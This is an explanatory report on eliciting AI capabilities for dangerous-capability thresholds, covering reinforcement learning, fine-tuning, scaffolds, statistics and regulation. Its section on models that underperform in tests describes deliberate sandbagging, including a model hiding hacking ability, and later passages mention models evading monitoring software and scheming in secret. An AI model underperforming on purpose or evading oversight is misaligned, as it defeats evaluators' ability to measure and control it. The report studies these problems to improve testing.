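Some of the base models' successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. In one set, they found sound reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of the 25 such problems the base model had solved. The same pattern appeared in programming tasks, where guessing is very unlikely to produce code that passes every test. They concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions already within the base model's range, and sometimes narrowed that range.

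They got a different result from *distillation*, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. A distilled model scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts they tried, which they took as evidence that it had learned new ways of reasoning. Training on demonstrations therefore seems able to teach a capability as well as reveal one, so testers can't tell from the method alone which has happened.

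Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the source of the improvement inside the answers. They ran a small base model and its trained version side by side on 120 competition problems. Wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, they used the trained model's choice, and otherwise they let the base model continue. This replaced about 4% of the tokens. They also tried smaller changes:

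| How the answer was written | Problems solved per attempt | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two disagreed | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

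The word "Alright" contains no mathematics, so the base model must already have had the ability behind that third of the gain. The 90.5% is weaker evidence of existing ability, because the trained model chose roughly 250 of the 6,217 tokens in an average mixed answer, and every choice affected what the base model wrote next. If a chess master chose a beginner's moves at the few critical points in a game, much of the skill would come from the master even though the beginner made most of the moves.

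Other studies use very little training data. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues cite *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) as showing that one example can be enough in some settings. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on one carefully chosen maths problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A maths problem contains no biology, so the model must already have known the biology, though it may still have learned a better general way of reasoning about what it knew.

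Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that it can when the training follows a curriculum, meaning that the problems are arranged in a planned order. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually do the same. They tested fairly small models on problems with a single final answer, so their results are weak evidence about agents that learn from long sequences of actions.

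Part of the disagreement is about what "having" an ability means. A base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts doesn't succeed reliably, so under Harding and Sharadin's definition, training it to do so gives it a capability it lacked. Attainable performance, however, includes what a model can achieve through repeated attempts. By that measure, if software can recognise the correct answer, the base model could already solve the problem, and training reduced the number of attempts it needed.

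### How much information training adds

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn the information criterion into a measurement. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on it. They then ask how short the program can be if it may use a particular model's weights. If *C(T)* is the length without the model and *C(T | M)* the length with it, then the information that the model contains about the task is:

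**I(T; M) = C(T) − C(T | M)**

The program includes whatever adapts the model to the task, such as a prompt, a set of training examples or some changed weights, so prompting and fine-tuning can be measured on the same scale. Before adaptation, the models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph of text, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Because the program was so small, the model must already have contained most of what it needed.

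The researchers also compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, a smaller Olmo3 model never got above 1.1% on GSM8K. After its initial training on text, it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. Once the developers had also trained it to follow instructions and reason, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. This suggests that the later training makes it easy to obtain a high score that the initial training had already made possible. However, the later stage included GSM8K's own training problems, which may explain some of the change.

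In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a model with 7.6 billion parameters. Its average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all the parameters gave 55.2%, so the 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the improvement. (Their best-known result, 91% on GSM8K, is harder to interpret because they give the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another.) Training on demonstrations needed changes 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to absorb irrelevant details of each demonstration, whereas a reward indicates only whether an answer was right.

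A 26-byte adjustment is too small to teach a model mathematics. But the Qwen models it was applied to may have been originally trained on similar problems, so the adjustment could partly be retrieving memorised solutions.

Researchers can find only upper limits on *C(T | M)*, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has discovered. They also have no good way to estimate *C(T)*, since that would mean finding the shortest program that does the task without a model. They can therefore show that training added little information, but can't calculate what share of the total it was.

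Program length also doesn't measure computation. A short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but no computer could finish the search. Measured by program length, even an excellent chess model would contain little information about chess, although it spares its user that search. The 26-byte adjustment is similarly short but took a lot of computation to find. For the GSM8K version, the model had to make about 90,000 attempts at practice problems before the researchers had the right 13 numbers.

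### Models that underperform in tests

Fine-tuning can reveal more of an underperforming model's capability than prompting can, whether or not it also teaches the model something new. A model might underperform deliberately, or because it has learned to avoid harmful subjects or to imitate an average human. Such a model can give weak answers to every new prompt, but fine-tuning can weaken whatever causes those answers because it changes the model's weights.

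Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that this works only if the model underperforms on the training tasks as well as on the test, because otherwise the training has nothing to correct. Taylor and colleagues had one model that underperformed on many tasks, and training it on science questions also raised its hacking score by 17 points. The method failed on their other model, which underperformed only on the hacking tasks. Training it on other subjects left its hacking score unchanged.

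The training must also penalise underperformance. If a model could do better than the people who write the demonstrations, copying their demonstrations may hold it back, as weak demonstrations did with the password-locked models. With reinforcement learning, the people or software judging the answers have to recognise a better one, and the model has to produce one occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce. Redwood Research also raises the possibility that a model might recognise demonstrations as text it didn't write, imitate them during training, and return to weak answers when it writes its own.

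Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train the model on examples of the task they are testing. This is the best protection against a model that underperforms selectively, but as the tic-tac-toe case showed, it is also the training most likely to teach the model a capability rather than reveal one it already had.

### Whether a threshold needs the distinction

Suppose two models fail a weapons test as released and pass after $2,000 of fine-tuning. One already had the ability, while the other learned it from the fine-tuning. Both are equally useful to an attacker with $2,000 and access to the weights, so a threshold for misuse should treat them alike. A threshold based on attainable performance does this, because it takes into account only what the fine-tuning costs.

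That cost has to include obtaining the training data. If a model passes only after training on a complete and correct protocol for making a pathogen, an attacker would need the protocol first, and would then gain little from a model that repeats it. Testers who train on expert material that attackers don't have can therefore overestimate the danger, just as they can with a scaffold full of expert knowledge. This objection doesn't apply if the training only removes refusals or uses examples that anyone can download.

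People who can only send prompts can't use an ability that appears after fine-tuning, so such an ability matters mainly if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, releases the weights or has them stolen. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure to open-weight models. If a model contains little information about a dangerous task, releasing it doesn't make the task much easier. For misuse, the useful part of the distinction between revealing and teaching is how much effort the model would save an attacker.

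Whether fine-tuning reveals or teaches a capability matters more when the threat is the model's own behaviour. Redwood Research separates tests of what a person could make a model do from tests of what the model might do by itself once deployed. If testers train a model to evade its monitoring software and it succeeds, they may have taught it a skill that the released version lacks. They can reduce this risk by training on different tasks from those in the test, but that training might not correct a model that underperforms only on the test tasks.

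## What changes when elicitation improves

Suppose a developer tests a model on hacking tasks, gets a score of 35% and releases it because the score is below the danger threshold of 60%. Nine months later, somebody gets 70% from the same weights. If attackers could already have reached 70% at release, the developer missed an existing danger. If the method is new, the model became more dangerous after release. If a rule requires developers to test with the best methods of the day, the rule has also become stricter without being rewritten.

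### Finding, danger and standard

Attainable performance, *A(M,b,t)*, is the best score that model *M* can reach with budget *b* and the methods known at time *t*, the set *E_t*. Let *F(t)* be the best score that testers have found by that time with the same budget. The three changes are then:

- *Changed finding*: *F(t)* rises while *A(M,b,t)* stays the same, because testers have discovered what others could already have reached.
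- *Changed danger*: *A(M,b,t)* rises with the budget held constant, because somebody has added a better method to *E_t*.
- *Changed standard*: a rule requires testers to search for *A(M,b,t)* as it stands on the day of the test, so the same words require more work as *E_t* grows.

A new elicitation method can change the standard for testing a model even if the model is no more dangerous than before. The method may not improve that model's performance, but testers have to try it to find out.

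The model in the example might have had this history:

| Month | Event | Best score found, *F(t)* | Attainable performance, *A(M,b,t)* |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The developer releases the model | 35% | 50% |
| April | Testers try a scaffold published the year before | 50% | 50% |
| September | Somebody publishes a new method | 50% | 70% |
| October | Testers try the new method | 70% | 70% |

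The finding changes in April and October, but the danger changes only in September. If the dangerous level is 60%, the developer's conclusion was true in January and became false in September, but if the level is 45%, it was already false in January. People who publish a method usually demonstrate it on a well-known model, so the finding and the danger often change on the same day and are easy to confuse.

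Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that a technique discovered later may reveal that a model was released without sufficient safeguards. "Reveal" is accurate when the finding changed because of work like Project Naptime, which combined tools and reasoning methods already in common use. But if a technique is really new, the safeguards may have been sufficient until somebody discovered it.

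Some methods are hard to classify because nobody has used them, but a competent person could easily have put them together. One solution is to count the cost of discovering a method as part of the cost of using it. If a programmer could have built a scaffold for $4,000, an attacker with $5,000 could have used it at release if running it cost no more than $1,000. This doesn't work for an original idea, because nobody can say in advance what it would cost to come up with one.

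The definitions also assume that the threat is a person misusing the model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that, for misuse, testers only need to consider capabilities that humans can elicit. A model acting by itself might use abilities that no tester has managed to elicit. If people later find a method that the model could already have been using, only their finding about the model has changed, not what it could do by itself.

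### Fixed words with a growing reach

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model can't provide dangerous help with hacking. It describes state-of-the-art elicitation as a process in which testers revise their prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little improvement. Ideally, they continue as long as any known approach would predictably produce a large gain. To learn of new approaches, they can follow public leaderboards for AI agents, code-sharing sites and new research papers. The EU's code of practice for AI developers also uses the phrase "state-of-the-art", so its requirements also change over time.

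American food law had a similar problem. The Delaney Clause of 1958 barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, and set no minimum amount. *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill, 1988) describes how better chemistry widened the ban. In the mid-1950s, laboratories usually reported pesticide residues below 0.05 parts per million "in all good faith, as zero". According to a 1979 government report, the smallest measurable amounts had fallen by up to seven orders of magnitude since 1930. A nearly identical clause covered dyes. In 1982, a newer technique confirmed that a green dye contained p-toluidine, an animal carcinogen that an older method had failed to detect, so the FDA had a legal problem although nobody's exposure had changed. In 1986, the FDA approved two other dyes that caused cancer in animals,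 arguing that the risk to people was trivial. It put the maximum risk at one in 19 billion for one dye and one in 9 million for the other. An appeals court overturned both approvals the next year because the law's wording allowed no such exception.

A rule that requires state-of-the-art elicitation resembles the food rule because it covers more as methods improve, even though its wording stays the same. But a better chemical test changes only the finding and the standard, not the food itself. A published elicitation method is available to attackers as well as testers, so it can also raise *A(M,b,t)*. Regulators who dismissed a higher score as merely the result of better measurement could miss a real increase in danger. In 1962, Congress limited the food problem for livestock drugs by allowing those that cause cancer if methods approved by the regulator found no residue in the food. Tying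 an AI rule to particular elicitation methods in the same way would keep the standard fixed, but attackers could still use newer methods.

### Wrong, unlucky or right at the time

European product liability law offers a way to judge a developer who looked for a danger and found none. Under a 1985 directive, producers were liable for harm caused by their defective products, even if they had not been careless, unless they could prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect. The European Court of Justice ruled in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) that the test was the most advanced knowledge, regardless of what the producer knew or what was usual in the industry, but that this knowledge had to be "accessible" when the producer put the product into circulation.

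A safety framework has a different purpose from compensation law, but the same test is useful. If a new finding shows that the model could already reach the dangerous level at release, the developer was wrong. It is to blame if the elicitation method that revealed this was public and affordable, even if most competitors would have missed it too. If the method was secret, the developer was unlucky, because no reasonable search would have found it. If the danger has changed since release, the developer was right at the time. A changed standard doesn't show that the developer was wrong or careless, because a fair judgement should use the methods available at release.

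Once *A(M,b,t)* reaches the dangerous level, the developer has a duty to add protection to the model, whether or not it was to blame. If the finding changed, the developer should also investigate why its testers missed the method, since they may have missed it on other models. If the danger changed, the original test may have been sound. If the standard changed, the developer has to use the new methods on its next model, and on models already released if the rule covers them.

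A developer can also judge a model's present abilities correctly but neglect how they might improve. *Safety Cases* (2024) notes that it is difficult to rule out that later advances in scaffolding will make a system dangerous. Some advances are easier to predict than others. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues thought that taking a majority vote among several answers might be a one-time gain, but expected better tools, prompts and agent scaffolds. If a developer releases a model that scores just below the threshold on tasks where scaffolds regularly improve, it can't reasonably treat the next improvement as unforeseeable.

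At least one developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, includes "capability improvements after the risk assessment" among the factors the developer could consider when judging its safeguards. The evaluation gave the framework 25% for how it accounts for such improvements and called for more detail on the methods and forecasts used to do so.

Product liability law is also starting to consider what becomes known after release. In 2024, the EU adopted *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* to replace its 1985 product liability directive. DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* reports that, according to the new directive's preamble, developers of software, including AI systems, should count as manufacturers. The new defence also takes into account knowledge that becomes available while the product is still within the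 manufacturer's control. By that test, a developer that still runs a model on its own servers could not rely only on what people knew at release.

### Four cases

Suppose one laboratory has a private technique that gets 70% from a model, everyone else can reach only 50%, and the dangerous level is 60%. The definition of *E_t* doesn't specify who has to know a method, so it helps to write *A_k(M,b,t)* for the best score that actor *k* can reach with the methods *k* knows. This score is 70% for the laboratory and 50% for attackers, so attackers can't yet reach the dangerous level. If the laboratory also developed the model, it can't claim to be unaware of the risk, because it knows that a single leak of the technique would put the model over the threshold. Another developer that tests a similar model and gets 50% is right about what attackers can do.

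The answer is different if only attackers have the technique. *Safety case template for frontier AI* notes that some actors have reasons to hide their improvements, and that a state might fine-tune a model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities. The model is then dangerous from the day of release, and a developer whose tests found no danger was unlucky.

If the laboratory publishes its technique, the danger increases because attackers can reach 70% as soon as they learn to use it. The standard for testing also changes, since testers elsewhere now have to try the technique, and their finding changes when they do. Developers that had found 50% were right until publication, and their duty to add protection begins then. The laboratory shares some responsibility because it gave attackers the method, but if it had kept the technique secret, other testers would have continued to underestimate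 the model's capabilities. It could tell developers and testing bodies first, so that they have time to retest and add safeguards before attackers learn the technique.

It may be unclear when a technique has become public. The European Court of Justice acknowledged that "accessible" would be difficult to interpret and left the problem to national courts. A method described in an obscure paper or sold to a few customers could be hard to classify.

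A technique may also need more expertise than the harmful task itself. Suppose a model produces a working protocol for growing a dangerous virus only if a virologist corrects every step, and anyone able to make the corrections could write the protocol alone. Novices gain nothing, because the cost of the procedure, *c(e)*, includes hiring the virologist and exceeds their budget, *b*. The virologist also gains little. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that sophisticated attackers might find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to spend heavily on elicitation. The new technique therefore doesn't show that a developer that found no dangerous capability at release was wrong.

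This reasoning has two limits. If the virologist can turn the corrections into a scaffold or a set of training examples, later users may not need the expertise, so the danger changes when somebody shares the scaffold or examples. Skilled attackers may also want a model so they can work at a larger scale. Barnett and Thiergart note that even a model below human level could attract them if automation made new kinds of attack possible. For example, somebody who can break into one company by hand might use such a model to attack a thousand.

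The last case is a technique that improves every model already released. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning sometimes used less than 0.01% as much computation as the original training. For GPT-4, whose training computation cost an estimated $50 million, that would be less than $5,000. Many people could afford such a technique, and a regulator that monitors only large training runs wouldn't notice them using it. Because the technique changes how dangerous every model is, all the developers have to reconsider their safeguards at the same time, even if they judged the danger correctly at release.

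Better elicitation may make a model more dangerous without moving it past a threshold that compares it with existing tools, because those tools can improve too. Shah and colleagues define a capability threshold as the level at which a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of success with older models and 25% with a new one, and the threshold is an increase of 10 percentage points. If a new elicitation technique raises these figures to 45% and 50%, the novice's chance of success with the new model doubles, but the difference is still 5 points and the model stays below the threshold. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from such techniques. If the new model's figure rose to 60% instead, the difference would be 15 points and the model would cross the threshold.

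In the first version of this example, the new model's developer can do little alone. Even if it withdrew its model, a novice using the older models would still have a 45% chance of success. If the older models are open-weight, their developers can't withdraw them, so most of the remaining work falls to governments and the people who protect the likely targets.

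## Specified effort against best achievable performance

Whether a new elicitation technique moves a model across a threshold depends on which definition of a capability the threshold uses. In the notation for attainable performance, *s(M,e)* is the score that model *M* averages under elicitation procedure *e*, and *T* is the dangerous level. The two definitions are then:

- *Specified-effort threshold*: the model has the capability if *s(M,e₀)* ≥ *T*, where *e₀* is one procedure that the rule's authors fixed in advance.
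- *Best-achievable threshold*: the model has the capability if *s(M,e)* ≥ *T* for at least one possible procedure *e*, whatever it costs and whether or not anybody has discovered it.

A milder version of the best-achievable threshold counts only procedures that people know at time *t* and can run within budget *b*. It compares *T* with attainable performance, *A(M,b,t)*.

If the fixed procedure *e₀* is known and within budget, its score can't exceed *A(M,b,t)*, which can't exceed the best achievable score. A model that reaches *T* with *e₀* therefore has the capability under every definition. The definitions give different results only for models that fall short with *e₀* but could reach *T* another way.

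### One model under three rules

A hypothetical model shows how large the disagreement can be. The threshold is a score of 50% on a set of hacking tasks. With 1 million tokens per task the model scores 35%, and each doubling of the budget adds 4 points, so it scores 43% with 4 million tokens, 51% with 16 million and 59% with 64 million. A year after the model's release, somebody publishes a scaffold that adds 10 points at every budget without any change to the weights.

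| Rule | Verdict at release | Verdict a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol: 4 million tokens, original scaffold | 43%, below | 43%, below |
| Protocol updated yearly: 4 million tokens, best scaffold of the day | 43%, below | 53%, above |
| Best known method: 64 million tokens, best scaffold of the day | 59%, above | 69%, above |

Testers who follow different rules can disagree about this model even if none of them has made a mistake. The new scaffold also reduces the tokens needed to reach the dangerous level, a score of 50%, from about 13.5 million per task to about 2.4 million, a change the fixed protocol does not detect.

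### The case for a fixed procedure

The argument for specified effort starts from what a rule has to do:

1. A threshold can bind developers only if different testers who apply it to the same model reach the same verdict.
2. The result of an open-ended search depends on who searches, how skilled they are and when they stop.
3. A fixed procedure gives the same result each time, apart from random variation.
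4. A binding threshold should therefore use a fixed procedure.

The third premise holds only if the procedure fixes a great deal. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives advice from a group of nine countries and the European Union to outside testers. It warns that different companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one of them limits how much text the model can read. Results also vary slightly when testers turn off deliberate randomness. The document advises testers to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and every setting, so that somebody else can rerun the test. (It mainly covers simpler tests than the hacking tasks here, but many of its practices apply to agents too.)

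The procedure also has to specify the number of tasks, because two honest testers using the same token budget could otherwise disagree. If the invented model attempts 100 tasks once each and solves 43, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 53%, which includes the threshold. With 400 tasks at the same success rate, the interval narrows to between about 38% and 48%.

Supporters also say that a fixed procedure makes models comparable. But a prompt written for one model may suit another badly, so the comparison partly measures the fit of the prompt. The Network responds by separating scoring from generation. It says testers should score every model in the same way, but may need different prompts and settings to find out what each can do. A rule could therefore fix the procedure for finding those prompts and settings, such as 40 hours of prompt-writing and $20,000 of computation for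 each model. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results again depend on the team's skill, which weakens the third premise.

A developer also benefits from knowing in advance what a rule requires. It can budget for the test before it trains the model, and a later discovery can't turn a lawful release into a violation. But a developer that knows the test could train a model to do badly in that one scaffold and keep the ability everywhere else. Regulators can make this harder by publishing the method but keeping the tasks secret, and by letting outside testers try a few variations. The Network also recommends preregistration, in which testers have their written experiment plans reviewed and approved before they get access to the model. This stops both sides from adjusting the procedure after seeing a score.

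### How a fixed procedure fails

After a year, the fixed protocol still gives 43%. This is accurate, but describes a way of using the model that no competent attacker would choose any more. The usual response is to update the protocol, as in the second row of the table. But scores from the new version aren't comparable with scores from the old one, so testers have to rerun older models or report both. The Network suggests numbering the versions of a test so that readers can tell a change of design from a bug fix. Updates also come late. If the scaffold had appeared a month after a yearly update, the official verdict would have been out of date for 11 months. A shorter cycle reduces the delay, but developers then know less about what next year's test will require.

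A fixed procedure can also be weak from the start if the developer writes it. With a few small runs, the developer of the invented model could estimate its curve and learn that any budget up to 8 million tokens gives a score of 47% or less, while 16 million gives 51%. It could then write one of the smaller budgets into the protocol. It could choose tasks in the same way. *Safety case template for frontier AI* acknowledges that its own argument could fail because commercial pressure to release the model might lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly on.

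Vague wording has a similar effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 75% for showing that its elicitation was thorough enough to match that of likely attackers. The developer's framework named its methods, but the evaluation called for specifics such as the amount of computation used in fine-tuning. A list of methods without amounts doesn't define a procedure, since a developer could satisfy it with an afternoon of work or six months of it.

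An outside body could write the protocol instead, ideally before the model exists. That removes the conflict of interest, but the outside body usually knows less than the developer about how to get good performance from the developer's models, so its protocol may be unintentionally weak.

The remaining objection is that attackers don't have to follow the protocol. An attacker who uses 16 million tokens per task gets 51% from the invented model, whatever the official test allows. Defenders of specified effort can answer that if a test's results predict what an attack could achieve, the test doesn't have to imitate one. At release, the model's score with 64 million tokens is 16 points higher than its score with 4 million. A threshold of 34% at 4 million tokens would therefore give the same verdict as a threshold of 50% at 64 million, with roughly a sixteenth of the tokens.

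This answer works as long as every model's curve has the same slope. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. A new model that scored 33% with 4 million tokens and gained 5 points per doubling would pass the small test but reach 53% with 64 million. Somebody therefore has to keep running the 64-million-token test on at least some models to check that the small one still predicts its result.

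### The case for best achievable performance

People who prefer to define a threshold by the best achievable performance argue that safeguards exist to prevent harm, and the harm somebody can do with a model depends on the best method they can find. If the weights are public, methods that people discover later matter too, because the developer can't withdraw the model. Nobody can weaken this kind of threshold by writing an easy protocol, because the definition doesn't specify one.

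The argument is stronger when the threat is the model's own behaviour. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that testers must then get close to the "true limit" of what the model can do. A protocol fixed at 4 million tokens would be a strange standard for a model that might decide for itself how long to work.

For misuse, though, "what could be done with the model" includes what someone could do with it after spending a great deal of money, even if they could have caused the same harm for less money without the model. A threshold that counts such cases doesn't measure how much danger the model adds, and a threshold with no limit on spending counts far too many of them.

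### Why an unlimited definition is empty

The problem is easiest to see with fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tuning counts as elicitation, and the unlimited definition puts no cap on the data or computation it may use.
2. With no cap, fine-tuning can change every weight in a model.
3. It can therefore turn a model into any other model with the same architecture (the same arrangement of weights), including a dangerous one.
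4. If one model with a given architecture is dangerous, then every model with that architecture has the dangerous capability.

If a capability threshold counts anything a model could do with unlimited elicitation, even an untrained network crosses it. Every dangerous language model started with random weights, so its entire training would count as eliciting something those weights could already do. Such a threshold can't help a developer decide which models to protect. Barnett and Thiergart mention further training among the things that could make a model succeed at a task it used to fail, but they don't make the argument about untrained networks.

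Leaving out fine-tuning, on Harding and Sharadin's view that a fine-tuned model is a new model, would not be enough, because the other means of elicitation have the same effect when they are unlimited. A scaffold could pass each task to a more capable model and return its answer. With unlimited attempts and software to check them, even UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks its tokens at random, would eventually produce a working attack. Leaving out fine-tuning would also ignore what a thief could do by fine-tuning stolen weights.

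A better reply is to count only what the model contributes. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability from scratch costs $50 million. If an attacker can add the ability to an existing model for $2,000, that model saves them nearly the whole cost. If adding it takes $49.9 million, the model saves them almost nothing, and it would be odd to say that the model had the ability all along. This use of the word is sensible, but it introduces a limit, because somebody has to decide how large the saving must be.

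Any workable version of the best-achievable threshold therefore has a budget, which makes it a threshold on *A(M,b,t)*. In practice, the two definitions differ less than they seem to, because both require a fixed budget and the remaining disagreement is over whether to fix the methods too. In the table, the fixed protocol specifies both, while the last row specifies only the budget of 64 million tokens.

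### What a failed search shows

A budget makes the definition meaningful, but tests still give only lower bounds on performance. Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell whether elicitation has been optimal.

A complication specific to language models is that they can pick up skills from their prompt. Testers often split a dangerous activity into component skills and test each one. A model that narrowly fails every test looks safe, yet it might learn the missing skills from what it reads during the task and carry out the whole activity.

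Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts numbers on how much a clean result is worth. The paper is a preprint from a company's research lab, APIsec Research Labs, but the arithmetic is elementary and easy to check. It compares two hypotheses about how often a model gives a harmful output under a particular test. On the worrying hypothesis the rate is *p*, and on the reassuring one it is *p*/2. If *n* independent prompts produce no harmful output, then:

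**likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n**

The ratio is the probability of the clean result under the worrying hypothesis divided by its probability under the reassuring one. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. If *p* is 1%, 458 clean prompts lower the ratio to 0.1, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. If *p* is 0.1%, even 520 clean prompts lower it only to 0.77, which is hardly any evidence.

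All these figures concern a rate under one procedure. Kaur stresses that the rate depends on the procedure and the scoring rule as well as on the model, and treats separately the question of whether the model could produce the harmful output under *any* procedure. For that question, the likelihood ratio of a clean result stays close to 1 however many prompts the testers use, because a model that could produce the output under some rare condition would usually give a clean result too. The two questions correspond closely to the two kinds of threshold. A large enough clean test can support the claim that a model is below a specified-effort threshold, but it is very weak evidence that the model is below a best-achievable one.

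That conclusion is right for a fixed list of prompts, but too pessimistic for a skilled search. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that some affordable method would bring a model to the dangerous level, and that a good team would find such a method 80% of the time if it existed. If the team searches and finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70), or about 8%. That is a good reason to worry less, though it doesn't prove that no such method exists.

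The 80% is the weak point in this calculation, because nobody knows how often elicitation teams find the abilities a model has. One way to estimate this is to hide abilities in models, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with passwords, and count how often a team recovers them. The resulting figure would probably be too high if hidden abilities are easier to find than those a model learned in ordinary training.

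Running more tests doesn't necessarily help, because tests can share a flaw. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue its own goals in secret. In their case against the argument, the reviewers objected that the tests of stealth were less independent than one would expect from their number. They also argued from experience in other safety-critical industries that tests of behaviour alone can't provide enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision.

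Best achievable performance may still be the right thing to care about, since many rules concern facts that nobody can establish with certainty. But the effect of such a rule depends on who has to prove what. If a developer must prove that no affordable method reaches the dangerous level, it can never release a model that comes anywhere near the threshold. If a regulator must prove that such a method exists, the threshold in practice applies only to the best score anybody has found so far.

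### The penalty for searching harder

A threshold based on the best score found gives developers an incentive to test less. Suppose two companies have identical copies of the invented model. One stops testing at 4 million tokens, gets a score of 43% and releases its copy with ordinary safeguards. The other pays about 16 times as much to test with 64 million tokens, gets 59% and must also pay for stronger safeguards, even though the two models are equally dangerous.

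The same pressure can lower the quality of testing in general. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which models how well testing tracks danger, leaves incentives for low-quality auditing as an open question. It suggests checking whether firms or governments pay for tests that are unlikely to detect dangerous capabilities sooner or measure them more accurately. If they do, their incentives may not be working.

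Specified effort avoids the penalty because nothing found outside the protocol changes the verdict. A developer can explore its model freely, which is an advantage because most knowledge about elicitation comes from such exploration. But the company that finds 59% could then release its model as if the true figure were 43% and still comply fully with the rule. Requiring it to report and act on the higher score would bring the penalty back.

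Regulators can reduce the penalty without removing it. They can set a minimum amount of searching for every developer, so that nobody gains by stopping at 4 million tokens. They can hold a developer responsible if somebody later reaches the dangerous level with a method that was public and affordable at release, which makes a shallow search risky. They can also require a wider safety margin from developers that search less. Perhaps the most direct remedy is to give the search to outside testers who earn the same fee whatever they find, although these testers still depend on the developer for access and may get little.

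### Luck in the winning score

Searching harder can also produce a score that is too high. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the invented model with 4 million tokens per task, testing each on a separate random sample of 100 tasks, and every prompt has a true score of 43%. Any one prompt has about a 9% chance of scoring 50% or more by luck. The chance that at least one does so is roughly 85%, and the best score will average about 52%. A team that reported its best result would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model had crossed the threshold.

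Rerunning the winner on new tasks corrects for this, but only if the team has kept some back. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the data used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets:

- *An exploratory set* of perhaps two to five tasks, which testers use to see how the model behaves.
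- *A tuning set*, typically 70% to 80% of the tasks, on which they compare prompts and settings.
- *An evaluation set*, typically 20% to 30%, which they don't look at until they have finished tuning.

The split removes the bias but makes the final score less precise. With 400 tasks, a team might use 4 for exploration, 300 for tuning and 96 for the final evaluation. On 96 tasks, even the model's best result at release, 59%, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 69%, which does not quite exclude a true score below the threshold. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. For a decision about a threshold, it would make sense to reserve many more tasks for the final evaluation.

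If developers know that reported scores tend to be inflated, they have an excuse to dismiss a score that is real, so the bias is a problem even though it leads to too much protection rather than too little. A prompt that succeeds only through luck or over-fitting is also no use to an attacker, who has to attack something the testers never saw. The bias affects average scores much more than individual successes. If software confirms that the model has broken into a machine, the break-in is real no matter how many attempts it took, but the team still needs fresh tasks to measure how often the model would succeed again.

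### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

Many of these problems come from searches that nobody planned or recorded properly. In July 2025, AISI published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which describes a checklist that its science of evaluations team developed over two months for use across the institute. The protocol says that existing methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a lesson from one experiment is hard to apply to the next.

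*Scientific rigour* involves choosing a suitable baseline, deciding what type of analysis to do and running a small pilot study before the main experiment. Researchers also have to avoid data leakage, in which information about the test tasks gets into the material used for tuning. They need a baseline because a score of 53% with a new scaffold means little unless they know that the same model gets 43% without it.

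*Internal knowledge sharing* requires everyone to report results, including negative ones, in the same format. This matters for thresholds because if a team publishes only the scaffold that worked, readers can't tell whether it was the second one the team tried or the fiftieth, so they can't judge how much luck was involved or how thorough the search was.

The third aim, *elicitation craftsmanship*, covers the quality of the attempts. The checklist includes finding and fixing egregious failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help. AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft, and treats the guidance on its more intuitive parts as norms that will keep changing.

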